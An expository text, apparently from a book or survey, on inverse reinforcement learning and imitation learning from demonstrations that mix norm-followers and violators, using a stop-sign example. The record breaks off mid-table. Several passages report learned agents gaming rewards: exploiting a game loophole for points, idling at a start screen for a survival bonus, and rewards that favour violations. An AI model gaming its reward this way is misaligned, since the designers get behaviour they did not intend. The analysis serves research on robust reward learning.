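A policy cloned from all these drivers stops 34% of the time, and would never stop if it always took its most probable action. A policy cloned from the followers alone stops 90% of the time, and would always stop, as the law requires, if it took its most probable action. Separating the types and then choosing the most probable action can therefore remove the followers' own lapses as well as the other drivers' violations, if the learner picks the right group.

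### Finding the types without labels

The calculation above took the shares and stopping rates as known. Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates them from the unlabeled records. It starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

1. In the expectation step, it uses the current estimates to give each driver a probability of belonging to each type.
2. In the maximization step, it re-estimates each type's share and stopping rate, counting each driver toward a type in proportion to that probability.

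Suppose the initial guess is that half the drivers are followers, who stop 60% of the time, and the rest stop 40% of the time. The probability of being a follower is then 77% for a driver with three stops and 23% for a driver with none. Re-estimating from these probabilities, followers make up 41% of drivers and stop 56% of the time, while the others stop 19% of the time. The gap in stopping rates has grown from 20 to 37 percentage points. After four rounds, the estimated share of followers is 36%, and the estimated stopping rates are 82% for followers and 7% for the others. If the counts match the table, the estimates eventually settle at the true values of 30%, 90% and 10%.

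The result of EM depends on the starting guess. If both groups start with the same stopping rate, the records provide no evidence for either type, and the groups never separate. If the guess gives the higher rate to the other group, EM finds the same two groups with their labels swapped. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but with complicated reward functions EM can settle on a poor solution, so researchers often try several starting points.

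### Why one visit is not enough

If we film each driver once, we can learn only that 34% of drivers stopped. This fits the true mixture, but it also fits a population where everyone stops 34% of the time, or one where 34% always stop and the rest never do. Filming more drivers would only make the 34% estimate more precise. Running the camera longer doesn't help either if it can't recognize returning cars.

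Data from a second visit show that 25% of drivers stop both times. That rules out a uniform population, where the figure would be about 12%. But these two percentages can't determine the model's three unknowns (the followers' share and the two stopping rates). For example, a population where 46% of drivers stop 74% of the time and the rest never stop would produce the same 34% and 25%.

A third visit distinguishes the two explanations, because the true mixture predicts that 21.9% of drivers stop all three times, while the alternative predicts 18.4%. In general, a mixture of K types has 2K − 1 unknowns, and identifying them requires at least that many visits per driver, so three types require five visits. This minimum assumes an unlimited number of drivers. If two types had stopping rates of 45% and 55%, estimating the mixture from three visits per driver would take a very large number of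 drivers.

### From stopping rates to reward functions

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, applied expectation-maximization to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their motivating example was a surveillance system that has to classify people as "normal" or "threatening" by their behavior. The expectation step estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each reward function. The maximization step then runs IRL once per reward function, weighting each trajectory by its probability of having come from that function. The researcher chooses the number of reward functions beforehand.

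The IRL method they designed for this step looks for the reward weights that make the observed actions most probable. They compared it with six others on demonstrations with a single reward function, in a grid of 256 squares. With 30 or more trajectories, it earned the highest average reward. However, the method can infer a preference from a coincidence. In their example, a traveler takes one of many equally short routes to a goal and happens to miss the puddles. The most probable explanation under the model is that the traveler dislikes puddles, even though going through them wouldn't have shortened the route. A mixture increases this risk because it divides the trajectories among types, so each type has fewer that could reveal the coincidence.

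Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also describe how to act for a new person whose type is uncertain. The learner averages the types' reward functions, weighting each by the probability that the person has that type, and finds the best policy for the average. This is sensible for one of their other examples, a home heating system that has to guess where its owner is driving, but less suitable for learning a norm. In the stop-sign mixture, norm-followers value stopping 2.2 units more than rolling, and self-interested drivers value it 2.2 units less. With no record of an individual driver, the learner gives norm-followers a weight of 30% and self-interested drivers 70%. The averaged reward then favors rolling by 0.88 units, so the learner would choose rolling even though it had identified the norm-following type.

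When the number of demonstrator types is unknown, the learner has to infer it too. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) does this by assigning each demonstration to an existing group or a new one. Before considering the behavior, the learner treats larger groups as more likely, and a parameter α controls how readily new groups form. With 100 demonstrations and α = 1, the prior probability of a new group is 1%.

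The tests used simulated grid worlds with known reward functions. One experiment varied the number of functions from one to six and compared the adaptive method with versions that always assumed two or five. Assuming too many or too few made imitation worse, while the adaptive method was less sensitive to the true number. Its performance still depended on α, which worked best between about 0.5 and 1 in a test with three reward functions. When learning norms, assuming too few groups could merge law-abiding drivers with merely cautious ones, and assuming too many could split law-abiding drivers by how hard they brake.

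In a mixture of constraints, types differ in the limits they observe. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of trucks and cars, which have to keep different distances from the vehicle in front. The method models which situations and actions are typical of each type, assigns each whole trajectory to the type that fits it best, and infers a separate constraint for each group. Using whole trajectories helps because different types often act alike at a given moment, as when everyone stops at the busy junction. Qiao and colleagues report that, in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, their method achieved better constraint recovery and control than the methods they compared it with.

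Their argument that the types can be identified relies on a theorem that no two policies produce the same long-run frequencies of situations and actions. Types with different policies therefore produce different frequencies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an unlabeled mixture of them can be decomposed in only one way. For example, the two types at the stop sign have different policies, but one visit per driver isn't enough to separate them. The method also assumes beforehand that all types are equally common. In the stop-sign example, this assumption would raise the probability that a driver who stopped on two of three visits is a follower from 0.79 to 0.90.

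Sorting the drivers doesn't remove the followers' own violations. If everyone with two or three stops goes into the follower group, about 6% of that group are really self-interested, and the group as a whole still rolls through on 10% of its visits. A hard constraint would fail on these violations, as it does in an unsorted population.

### When people change their motives

A driver may obey the law on a relaxed Sunday and ignore it when late for work. If motives change between visits, it is a mistake to assign each driver a single type. In the extreme case, every driver has an independent 30% chance of following the norm on each visit. About 3.9% of drivers would stop on all three visits, compared with 21.9% under stable types, and the records would look as if every driver had the same 34% chance of stopping.

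*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) allows the motive to change within a trajectory. Its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), assumes that the probability of switching to another motive depends only on the current motive. It uses expectation-maximization (EM) to jointly estimate each motive's reward function and the switching probabilities. This works only if motives last long enough to produce several related actions in a row.

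Zhu and colleagues applied the method to mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. For water-deprived mice, two motives gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. One, which they named "thirsty", led the mice to the water, and the other, "tired", led them back to the entrance.

In another experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. They chose correctly on 74% of trials overall, but on 86% when the model inferred an "exploitation" motive and on 64% and 56% under the other two motives. The statistical criterion supported either two or three motives, and the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically.

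A driver who loses patience after several delays doesn't fit this model, because the chance of switching depends on what happened earlier. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network with memory to predict switches from the history. To test it, they simulated a traveler who becomes frustrated by barriers. Each barrier adds 15 percentage points to the probability of giving up, to a maximum of 90%. The table shows the average error in the value of the recovered behavior, with lower numbers being better:

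| Method | Heading for the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Switching with memory (PRISM) | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Switching without memory (HIQL) | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One reward throughout | 2.06 | 6.74 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both motives, but their figures show that a single-reward model had lower error for the motive of heading for the goal. The single-reward model had higher error than both switching models for the motive of giving up. An average score could hide a similar failure in norm learning if a model fitted the self-interested motive well and the norm-following one badly.

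The model's fit to recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm kept improving as the researchers increased the number of motives from two to six, but this doesn't establish that the extra motives are real. The researchers used four motives for illustration, corresponding roughly to approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, because larger numbers produced segments too brief to interpret.

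None of these experiments mixes a known share of norm-followers with demonstrators who break the norm for gain, and then scores the learner against the norm. The switching models infer goals rather than rules, and Qiao and colleagues assume that each type respects some constraint. Cranefield and colleagues, whose Bayesian learner appeared earlier, controlled the share of travelers who ignored the norms, but those travelers chose routes at random. In a direct test, some demonstrators would follow a rule hidden from the learner, the rest would maximize their own reward, and the share of each type would vary. Self-interested demonstrators should be the majority in some cases, because a learner that copied the larger group would then fail.

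### Are there really two types of people?

EM returns as many types as the researcher requests, so a two-type fit doesn't show that people come in two types. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) fitted a mixture model to people's decisions about money for themselves and others. They found a strongly altruistic type, a moderately altruistic type and a type that disliked having less than the other person. No purely selfish type emerged, and the three types were stable over time. A two-type model could still split such a population into a more generous and a less generous group, but it would be misleading to call the less generous group self-interested.

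Altruism also differs from following a norm. An altruistic driver with no respect for traffic law could roll through an empty junction, since nobody else is affected. Respect for a norm may also depend on what others do. In the traffic-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues, many participants would wait only if enough others did. A mixture with fixed stopping rates could classify these conditional followers as law-abiding in a town where most drivers stop and as self-interested in a town where few do.

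Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate each driver's concern for others on a continuous scale called social value orientation. In their model, a driver maximizes

cos(φ) · own reward + sin(φ) · other driver's reward.

An angle φ of 0° means the driver cares only about their own reward, 45° means equal concern for both drivers, and 90° means concern only for the other driver. For example, suppose merging now would save a driver three seconds but delay someone else by five. If each second counts equally, the driver merges when φ is below about 31°. Including this angle reduced the error in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%. This supports the idea that drivers differ in how much they care about others, but it does not support the idea that they fall into distinct groups or that the angle measures respect for rules.

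Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned AI*, used IRL to learn altruistic behavior from different cultural groups in an online virtual world. The learned rewards reflected each group's average behavior and carried over to new situations that called for altruism. The researchers knew which group each participant belonged to, so the learner did not have to infer it. Each group's average also combines its more and less altruistic members, so the method does not separate norm-followers from self-interested demonstrators within a group.

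### Which group should the machine copy?

Even if EM separates the drivers perfectly, it doesn't identify which group follows the norm. Swapping the two groups' labels leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so no amount of footage can resolve this. Choosing the larger group would fail here because 70% of the drivers are self-interested. Zhu and colleagues could recognize thirst because they knew where the water was and which mice had been deprived of it. A learner trying to discover an unknown norm may have no comparable information.

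A few labeled examples can supply that clue. Suppose EM has found the two groups and an expert identifies one driver as a norm-follower. If the learner assumes that the norm-followers are the group that better fits this driver's record, it will be right 97% of the time, because a follower stops at least twice in three visits with probability 0.972. With three such drivers and a majority vote, it will be right 99.8% of the time. But the expert has to identify followers using evidence other than those same three visits, or the labels add no information.

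Fixing the self-interested type beforehand is another option. Suppose that drivers stop 10% of the time at an otherwise identical junction without a sign. The learner can use this rate for the self-interested type, leaving only the followers' share and stopping rate to estimate. Two visits are then enough. If s is the followers' share and p their stopping rate, the two facts from before require

s · (p − 0.1) = 0.34 − 0.1 = 0.24 and s · (p² − 0.01) = 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24.

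Dividing the second equation by the first gives p + 0.1 = 1, so p is 90% and s is 30%. This method also shows which group is which, since the group whose behavior is fixed by assumption is self-interested and the other contains whatever self-interest doesn't explain. But if the assumption about self-interested behavior is wrong, the learner may again mistake an ordinary preference for a norm.

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, use a related decomposition, with one task reward shared by all demonstrators and a separate reward for each strategy. Tennis players, for example, all want to win but play in different styles. In two simulated tasks and one with a table-tennis robot, they report recovering both parts better than earlier methods did. For learning norms, the strategy rewards may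 be the useful part. If law-abiding and self-interested drivers all want to reach their destinations, the shared reward would capture that goal, and respect for stop signs would appear as the strategy of a minority. A designer who kept only the shared reward would discard the norm. The method also assumes that everyone performs the shared task nearly optimally and that the learner knows which demonstrations belong to which strategy.

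### Skill, circumstances and degrees of compliance

The types may reflect something other than respect for the norm. Under the earlier choice model, a 90% stopping rate means that the norm weight exceeds the cost of stopping by 2.2 units, and a 10% rate means that it falls short by 2.2. This 4.4-unit difference between the types could come from their respect for the law or from how costly or useful stopping is to them. Drivers of large vans may stop because they can't see around the corner, and new drivers because they need more time to judge whether the road is clear, but EM would group both with the norm-followers.

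Two other works give examples where the difference comes from circumstances. *LiMIIRL* (2021) found distinct driving styles in GPS records of real drivers, but also points out that a taxi driver may choose a different route depending on whether the passenger wants to save money or time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) describes a driver who leaves the highway when an electronic toll takes effect. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues studied mice with free access to water in the same maze, an "exploring" motive replaced the "thirsty" one.

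Recording each driver in several settings helps here. A van driver who stops because they can't see well should stop about as often at an identical junction without a sign, whereas a norm-follower should stop much less often there. Adding vehicle type, visibility and driving experience to the model can also account for some of the differences. But if all the law-abiding drivers in the data also drive vans, and none is recorded at a junction without a sign, the model can't separate the two explanations.

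People may also lie on a continuum, with every degree of respect for the norm between indifference and complete obedience. Suppose that drivers' stopping rates follow a smooth distribution with the same average and spread as the two-type mixture. Specifically, let it be a beta distribution, with most drivers near 0% or 100% but some at every rate in between. The two models make similar predictions:

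| Stops in three visits | Two types, per 1,000 drivers | Continuum, per 1,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 511 | 521 |
| 1 | 178 | 146 |
| 2 | 92 | 124 |
| 3 | 219 | 209 |

A statistical test would usually distinguish these with 1,000 drivers, but usually not with 100. Other continuous distributions would match the three-visit counts exactly. A learner could avoid choosing between types by giving each demonstrator a continuous reliability weight.

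The choice between the two-type model and the continuum may matter little for finding drivers to imitate. For drivers who stopped on all three visits, the two-type model predicts a 90% chance of stopping next time, and the continuum predicts 88%. The predictions differ more for drivers who stopped twice, at 74% and 61% respectively. A learner that needs only the most reliable demonstrators could use the first group under either model and leave out the uncertain cases.

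## Learning from ranked demonstrations

The mixture models could sort drivers into groups but couldn't identify which group followed the law. A judge can supply that information by comparing demonstrations. The judge only has to say which of two trips was better, without stating the rule or producing a perfect example of it. From enough comparisons, a learner can work out what makes a trip better and then drive better than any of the demonstrators.

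### Explaining a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call their version of this idea trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX). A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and the sum over a trajectory τ is its total, R(τ). The predicted probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i is

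P(j better than i) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)).

Training minimizes the pairwise ranking loss, the sum of −log P over all pairs the judge ordered. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward. T-REX learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, rather than one that makes them look nearly optimal, as in ordinary IRL.

Suppose an examiner ranks three trips, each past ten empty junctions with stop signs:

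| Trip | Violations | Minutes | Examiner's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20 | Worst |
| B | 5 | 24 | Middle |
| C | 2 | 20 | Best |

Let the learned reward be R = −w · violations + m · minutes. Trip B then beats A by 3w + 4m, C beats B by 3w − 4m, and C beats A by 6w. With both weights at zero, the loss is 2.08. Setting w to 1 reduces it to 0.10, but then changing m from zero to 0.5 raises it to 0.32. For any positive w, the best value of m is zero, because a preference for long or short trips would improve the fit to one comparison and worsen the fit to another. Learning from the ranking therefore isolates violations as the feature that matters, even though every trip contains some.

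A policy cloned from all three drivers rolls through half the junctions, and one cloned from the best driver rolls through 20% of them. A policy that maximizes the learned reward on the same route stops at all ten, which no driver did. Going beyond the demonstrations in this way is called reward extrapolation.

The weight w here measures how much the examiner dislikes violations, not how much the drivers do, so the drivers' own lapses don't distort it. But the ranking doesn't determine how large w is, because the loss keeps falling as w grows.

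Comparisons also reduce the ambiguity of IRL. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, each comparison can add a linear constraint on the set of possible rewards. Brown and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison halves that set, so seven would eliminate about 99% of it. Real comparisons overlap and usually eliminate less.

### Twelve demonstrations per game

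Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to run forward as fast as possible. The demonstrators were partly trained reinforcement learners, ranked by their true reward. In seven of eight setups, with 9 to 40 demonstrations each, T-REX traveled farther than the best demonstration. Trained on the nine worst demonstrations of the Half-Cheetah robot, for example, it covered 46.9 units, while the best of the nine covered 12.5. The exception was a setup with a four-legged robot called Ant, where T-REX covered only 7.3 units and the best demonstration covered 54.6.

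They then gave T-REX 12 demonstrations of each of eight Atari games. In one version they ranked the demonstrations by true score. In the other, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance, with six votes per pair. The table shows how often the majority agreed with the true ranking and what T-REX scored with each kind of ranking:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers | T-REX, workers' ranking |
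|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. Ranking accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, since T-REX succeeded on Beam Rider, where the workers' ranking was 63% accurate, and failed on Pong, where it was 80% accurate. When the demonstrators were human novices, ranked by score, T-REX beat the best of them in three of five games.

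In a separate test with Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. The researchers created these errors by swapping neighbors in the ranking, so most of the errors involved demonstrations of similar quality. A judge who consistently prefers the wrong behavior would do more damage at the same error rate.

To get more training examples from so few demonstrations, T-REX compares short snippets and gives each the rank of the trajectory it came from. This is risky for norms that apply only at rare moments. If trips A and C each last 1,000 steps and their violations fall at random, a pair of 50-step snippets shows more violations in A about 31% of the time and fewer about 7% of the time. The remaining pairs have equal numbers of violations, so a learner may fit some other difference between the two drivers. T-REX's failure on long games such as Hero may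 have a related cause. *SPLASH!* (2025), which adapts ranking methods to long adversarial tasks, suggests that different stages of a long task are hard to compare.

### Letting noise make the ranking

Ranking takes effort, so Brown and colleagues replaced the judge with a procedure they call disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX):

1. It clones a policy from unranked demonstrations.
2. It runs the clone with different amounts of noise ε, where ε is the probability of replacing the clone's action with a random one.
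3. It ranks the resulting trajectories by noise, with the least noisy first, and applies T-REX.

The method assumes that the clone does better than random behavior and that more noise makes it worse. Features then look desirable if they become less common as noise increases, and undesirable if they become more common.

The researchers generated five trajectories at each of 20 noise levels from a single demonstration for the robots, and 20 at each of five levels from ten demonstrations for Atari. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, with gains of 77% for Hopper and 418% for Half-Cheetah. On Pong it scored below the average demonstration. These scores, like those for T-REX on Atari, are the best of three training runs.

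D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, so it captures that one trajectory is worse than another but not by how much. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), by Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, argues that pairwise ranking methods rest on incorrect assumptions, and instead estimates how much each noise level reduces performance. Its method, SSRR, uses IRL to get a rough reward from the demonstrations and scores the noisy trajectories with it. It then fits an S-shaped curve to these scores and trains a new reward to match the curve, so a small loss of performance lowers the reward only slightly.

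*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) reports a follow-up comparison in which SSRR scored 2,853 on Half-Cheetah, where the best demonstration scored 1,246, and 3,944 on Ant, where the best scored 1,559. But SSRR still relies on the assumption that noise makes behavior worse. If the demonstrations are contaminated, its rough initial reward could also favor the violations.

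### Better at what?

In all these experiments, a better demonstration meant a higher score or a longer distance, but a norm can conflict with both. Suppose three drivers take the same route in the same traffic and fail to stop at 8, 5 and 2 of its ten junctions, and every stop adds three seconds. If the judge ranks them by arrival time, the driver with the most violations comes first. T-REX would then learn to reward violations. Because it extrapolates beyond its demonstrators in the direction of the ranking, its policy would roll through all ten junctions, while a clone would stop at half of them.

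In Q*bert, T-REX learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that none of the demonstrations contained. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. Neither is a violation if the score is all that matters, but a designer who also wanted fair play would have needed a different ranking.

Brown and colleagues also ranked trajectories by when a learning agent produced them, on the assumption that later attempts are better. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most of the robot tests. But practice can improve skill while weakening compliance. If a new driver stops fully at stop signs but rolls through them a year later, ranking by date would treat the later driving as better and teach the bad habit.

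Ranking by compliance avoids these problems but needs a judge who knows the norm. Mechanical Turk workers who were given a short description of each game's goal still chose wrongly in 12% to 41% of the pairs. With a social norm, judges may not even know that the norm exists. Someone unaware of the stop rule might prefer the smoother trip, and a majority vote among six such people would not correct the mistake.

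A knowledgeable judge may also care about things other than the rule. If the examiner would forgive a violation that saves ten minutes, the learned reward will include the same trade-off. To learn the rule as a strict limit, the learner needs comparisons in which even a very fast unlawful trip ranks below a slow lawful one.

Such a judge's time may be scarce. Comparing every pair takes 66 judgments for 12 demonstrations but 4,950 for 100. Several methods reduce this work:

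- Zheng, Zhou and Chen (2023), in *Genetic Imitation Learning by Reward Extrapolation*, start from one good and one bad trajectory. They splice pieces of the two together and rank the results by how much comes from the good one.
- *TROFI* (2025) needs a ranking of only part of a dataset. It trains a reward with the T-REX loss and uses it to score all the remaining recordings.
- Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", so 100 demonstrations need only 100 judgments. They report that their method matches or outperforms earlier rating and preference methods on simulated robots, with both human and simulated ratings.

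Ratings seem well suited to learning norms, because an examiner can call every unlawful trip "bad" without deciding which was worst. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their method's set of solutions is minimal and complete, but this guarantee doesn't help if the raters don't know the norm.

### When noise makes a violator more lawful

D-REX has no judge, so its ranking can reflect the norm only if violations become more common as behavior gets noisier. That assumption may be reasonable for mistakes, but it can fail for violations committed for gain. Brown and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps unsuccessfully, to maximize the true reward, but a driver who deliberately ignores the stop sign isn't trying to follow the norm.

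Their own formula shows when the premise fails. If the clone chooses the right action with probability β from a set of |A| actions, only one of which is right, the probability of a wrong action is

(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.

This rises with the noise ε only if β is greater than 1/|A|, meaning that the clone chooses correctly more often than chance. Brown and colleagues then assume that |A| is large, which makes the condition easy to satisfy. At the empty junction, however, there are just two actions, stopping and rolling, and the drivers stop only 20% of the time:

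| Random actions | Violations by a clone that stops 20% of the time | Violations by a clone that always takes its most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
| Half | 65% | 75% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Noise makes both clones obey the law more often. D-REX would still rank the least noisy trajectories highest, infer that rolling is desirable, and train a policy that always rolls. This is deduced from the formula and is not an experimental result. The demonstrators in Brown and colleagues' tests were partially trained agents pursuing the true score, so no test included a competent demonstrator that broke the rules.

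D-REX's premise that noise makes behavior worse holds for some norms but not others. If a norm requires stopping, and stopping is one of 20 possible actions, random behavior would break it 95% of the time, as the premise predicts. The premise is more likely to fail for prohibitions. If driving in the bus lane is one of 20 actions and the clone does it 80% of the time, complete randomness cuts that to 5%. Some violations, such as weaving through traffic, take skill and disappear when the driver becomes erratic. Noise would probably cause more crashes, so D-REX might correctly learn to avoid crashes while also learning to weave.

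A similar problem can arise in ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that a robot taking random actions stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backward does worse than random at moving forward. Adding noise to the backward runner would therefore improve it. They also note that noise has little effect at unimportant moments, such as when a robot is standing idle. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) likewise warns that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains, and avoids assuming that it does by inferring different levels of expertise within the data.

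As an alternative, Chen and colleagues produce worse behavior by training weaker imitators, using fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or stronger limits on the network's weights. Limiting the weights worked very well on Half-Cheetah, where the final policy scored 8,022. On Ant, all three methods scored about 950, below the average demonstration. For learning norms, the objection to noise also applies to weaker imitators, because a poor imitation of a rule-breaker may break the rule less often.

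### Extrapolating to a parked car

Even a correct ranking by compliance can lead to bad behavior. In the examiner example, the learned reward depends only on the number of violations, so a parked car gets the same top score as a lawful trip. All three demonstrators completed the route, so the ranking contained no evidence that completing it matters.

Cautious driving causes a similar problem. Suppose the examiner watches trips at 70, 60 and 50 km/h on a road with a limit of 50 and ranks the slower ones higher. A reward that rises as speed falls explains the ranking perfectly, but a policy that maximizes it keeps the car parked. The examiner would have ranked a parked car last, but the ranking doesn't show this because none of the trips included one.

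Something close to this happened in the Atari experiments. Brown and colleagues found that the reward learned by D-REX often gave agents a small bonus for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it indefinitely. They fixed this by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, and that in very risky situations doing nothing may be best. On Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games without a clear win or loss.

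A learner can beat its demonstrators without understanding what they were trying to do. As a check on D-REX, Brown and colleagues trained agents with a reward of 1 for every moment they survived. These agents scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest, where an agent can survive by doing nothing. But they beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, even though their reward wasn't learned from demonstrations. Testing only on those three games would not have distinguished staying alive from playing well.

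A ranking also can't separate features that always occur together. If the drivers who roll through stop signs are also the ones who speed, the learner may conclude that the examiner dislikes speed, and so drive slowly through every stop sign. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information could each make them worse. Maximizing the mistaken reward pushed the policy into situations unlike the training data, where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low.

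A learned reward can closely match the true reward on recorded trajectories and still produce a poor policy. One of Chen and colleagues' weaker-imitator methods learned rewards whose correlation with the true reward averaged 0.94 on both robots, but the policies trained on its best rewards did worse than the average demonstration.

Training can even reinforce a mistake. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) analyzes a training rule that raises a demonstration's reward more if the model already rates it highly. Training then amplifies any accidental preference in the untrained model until the model settles on its own ranking of the demonstrations. If the model happens to favor an unlawful trip at first, training could entrench that preference.

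The judge could catch many of these errors by also ranking what the trained policy does. The judge would then put the parked car at the bottom of the list, and the learner would have to find a reward that fits that ranking. T-REX saves labor by leaving this step out. Brown and colleagues needed at most 66 comparisons per game, while an earlier method that collected comparisons during training used 3,400.

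## Filtering and weighting demonstrations of unequal quality

A learner can also use information about quality without comparing trips or training on a learned reward. It can keep behavior cloning and let better demonstrations count for more. Weighted cloning looks for the policy π that minimizes

L = −Σ wᵢ · log π(aᵢ|sᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of recorded action i. Plain cloning gives every action the same weight, and filtering gives each one a weight of 0 or 1.

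At the empty junction, where 10 drivers stopped and 40 rolled through, the weighted clone stops with probability

10 · w_stop / (10 · w_stop + 40 · w_roll).

With equal weights, the clone stops 20% of the time. A stop has to count 4 times as much as a roll for the clone to stop half the time, and 36 times as much for it to stop 90% of the time. Researchers have based such weights on people's confidence in a demonstration, agreement among demonstrators, estimates of each demonstrator's skill, and the effect of each demonstration on the trained policy.

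### Confidence labels on a fifth of the data

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask a labeler how likely it is that a recorded action came from the best policy in the data. As with ranking, the labeler doesn't have to be a good performer. If r is the labeler's confidence and α is the share of good data overall, Bayes' rule gives the action a weight of r/α. Their algorithm, 2IWIL, extends a few labels to a whole dataset:

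1. The labeler scores a random subset of the actions, and the average score serves as the estimate of α.
2. A classifier learns from the scored and unscored actions to predict the score.
3. The classifier scores the remaining actions.
4. A second network learns to tell the weighted demonstrations from the policy's own behavior, while the policy learns to make this harder.

The fourth step replaces the cloning loss with a weighted form of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) but uses the weights for the same purpose.

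Wu and colleagues tested 2IWIL on simulated robots. One fully trained agent and two partly trained ones contributed equally to the data, so about 67% of it was bad. A simulated labeler scored 20% of the actions. On a scale from 0 for random behavior to 1 for the best agent, a learner that used only the scored actions reached about 0.2 on the Walker robot and at least 0.4 on the other robots. 2IWIL did much better by also using the unscored actions.

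A variant called IC-GAIL reached near-optimal policies in four tasks. It mixes the learner's behavior with behavior that the labels mark as bad and trains the learner until the mixture resembles the contaminated dataset, so the learner only has to supply the good part. Both methods still performed well when the researchers added random errors to the scores, but the tests did not include a labeler who consistently preferred the wrong behavior.

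### Agreement among demonstrators

Without labels, a learner can assume that most of the data is good. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, do this with a method called RIL-Co:

1. It splits the demonstrations in half and assigns a classifier to each half.
2. It records what the current policy does.
3. Each classifier picks the actions in its half that look least expert and passes them to the other classifier as examples of bad behavior.
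4. Each classifier learns to separate its half of the demonstrations from a mixture of the policy's behavior and the bad examples it received.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to act in ways that the first classifier rates as expert, and the process repeats from the second step.

Exchanging examples makes each classifier less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. The classifiers also use a symmetric loss, which means that the penalty for calling an action good and the penalty for calling it bad always add up to the same number. With such a loss, the classifier that best separates the contaminated demonstrations from the mixture is also the one that best separates experts from non-experts, provided that

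α − κ(1 − λ) > 0.

Here α is the share of demonstrations from experts, and λ is the share of bad examples in the mixture. The number κ rises from 0 to 1 as the policy comes to behave like the experts. Tangkaratt and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so the condition holds throughout training only if α is above 0.5.

The data used to test RIL-Co combined 10,000 actions from a well-trained agent with up to 7,500 from five weaker versions of it. On four simulated robots, RIL-Co performed best when 20%, 33% or 43% of the data came from the weaker versions, while the other methods got significantly worse. On clean data, GAIL tended to do better than RIL-Co. The symmetric loss and the exchange of examples were both necessary for good performance.

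### When most drivers break the law

At the empty junction, only ten of the 50 drivers (20%) obey the law, and nothing in RIL-Co's training identifies them as the experts, because the method treats the majority as expert. If its classifiers correctly pick out the minority, its theorem implies that it will discard the ten law-abiding drivers and learn to roll through without stopping, as the other 40 do.

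With α at 0.2, any λ above 0.8 satisfies the inequality, so the theory doesn't strictly require a majority of good demonstrations. But it does require that the bad examples really are bad, and RIL-Co selects them itself. To fix this, someone who knows the law has to identify the bad examples.

Suppose that ten of the drivers always stop, the other 40 never do, and an expert labels one driver in ten. These five labels will cover one law-abiding driver and four violators on average. If both kinds appear, a classifier that can see whether a car stopped can extend the labels to all 50 drivers. The result depends on how the learner uses them:

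| Treatment | Weight of a stop | Weight of a roll | How often the clone stops |
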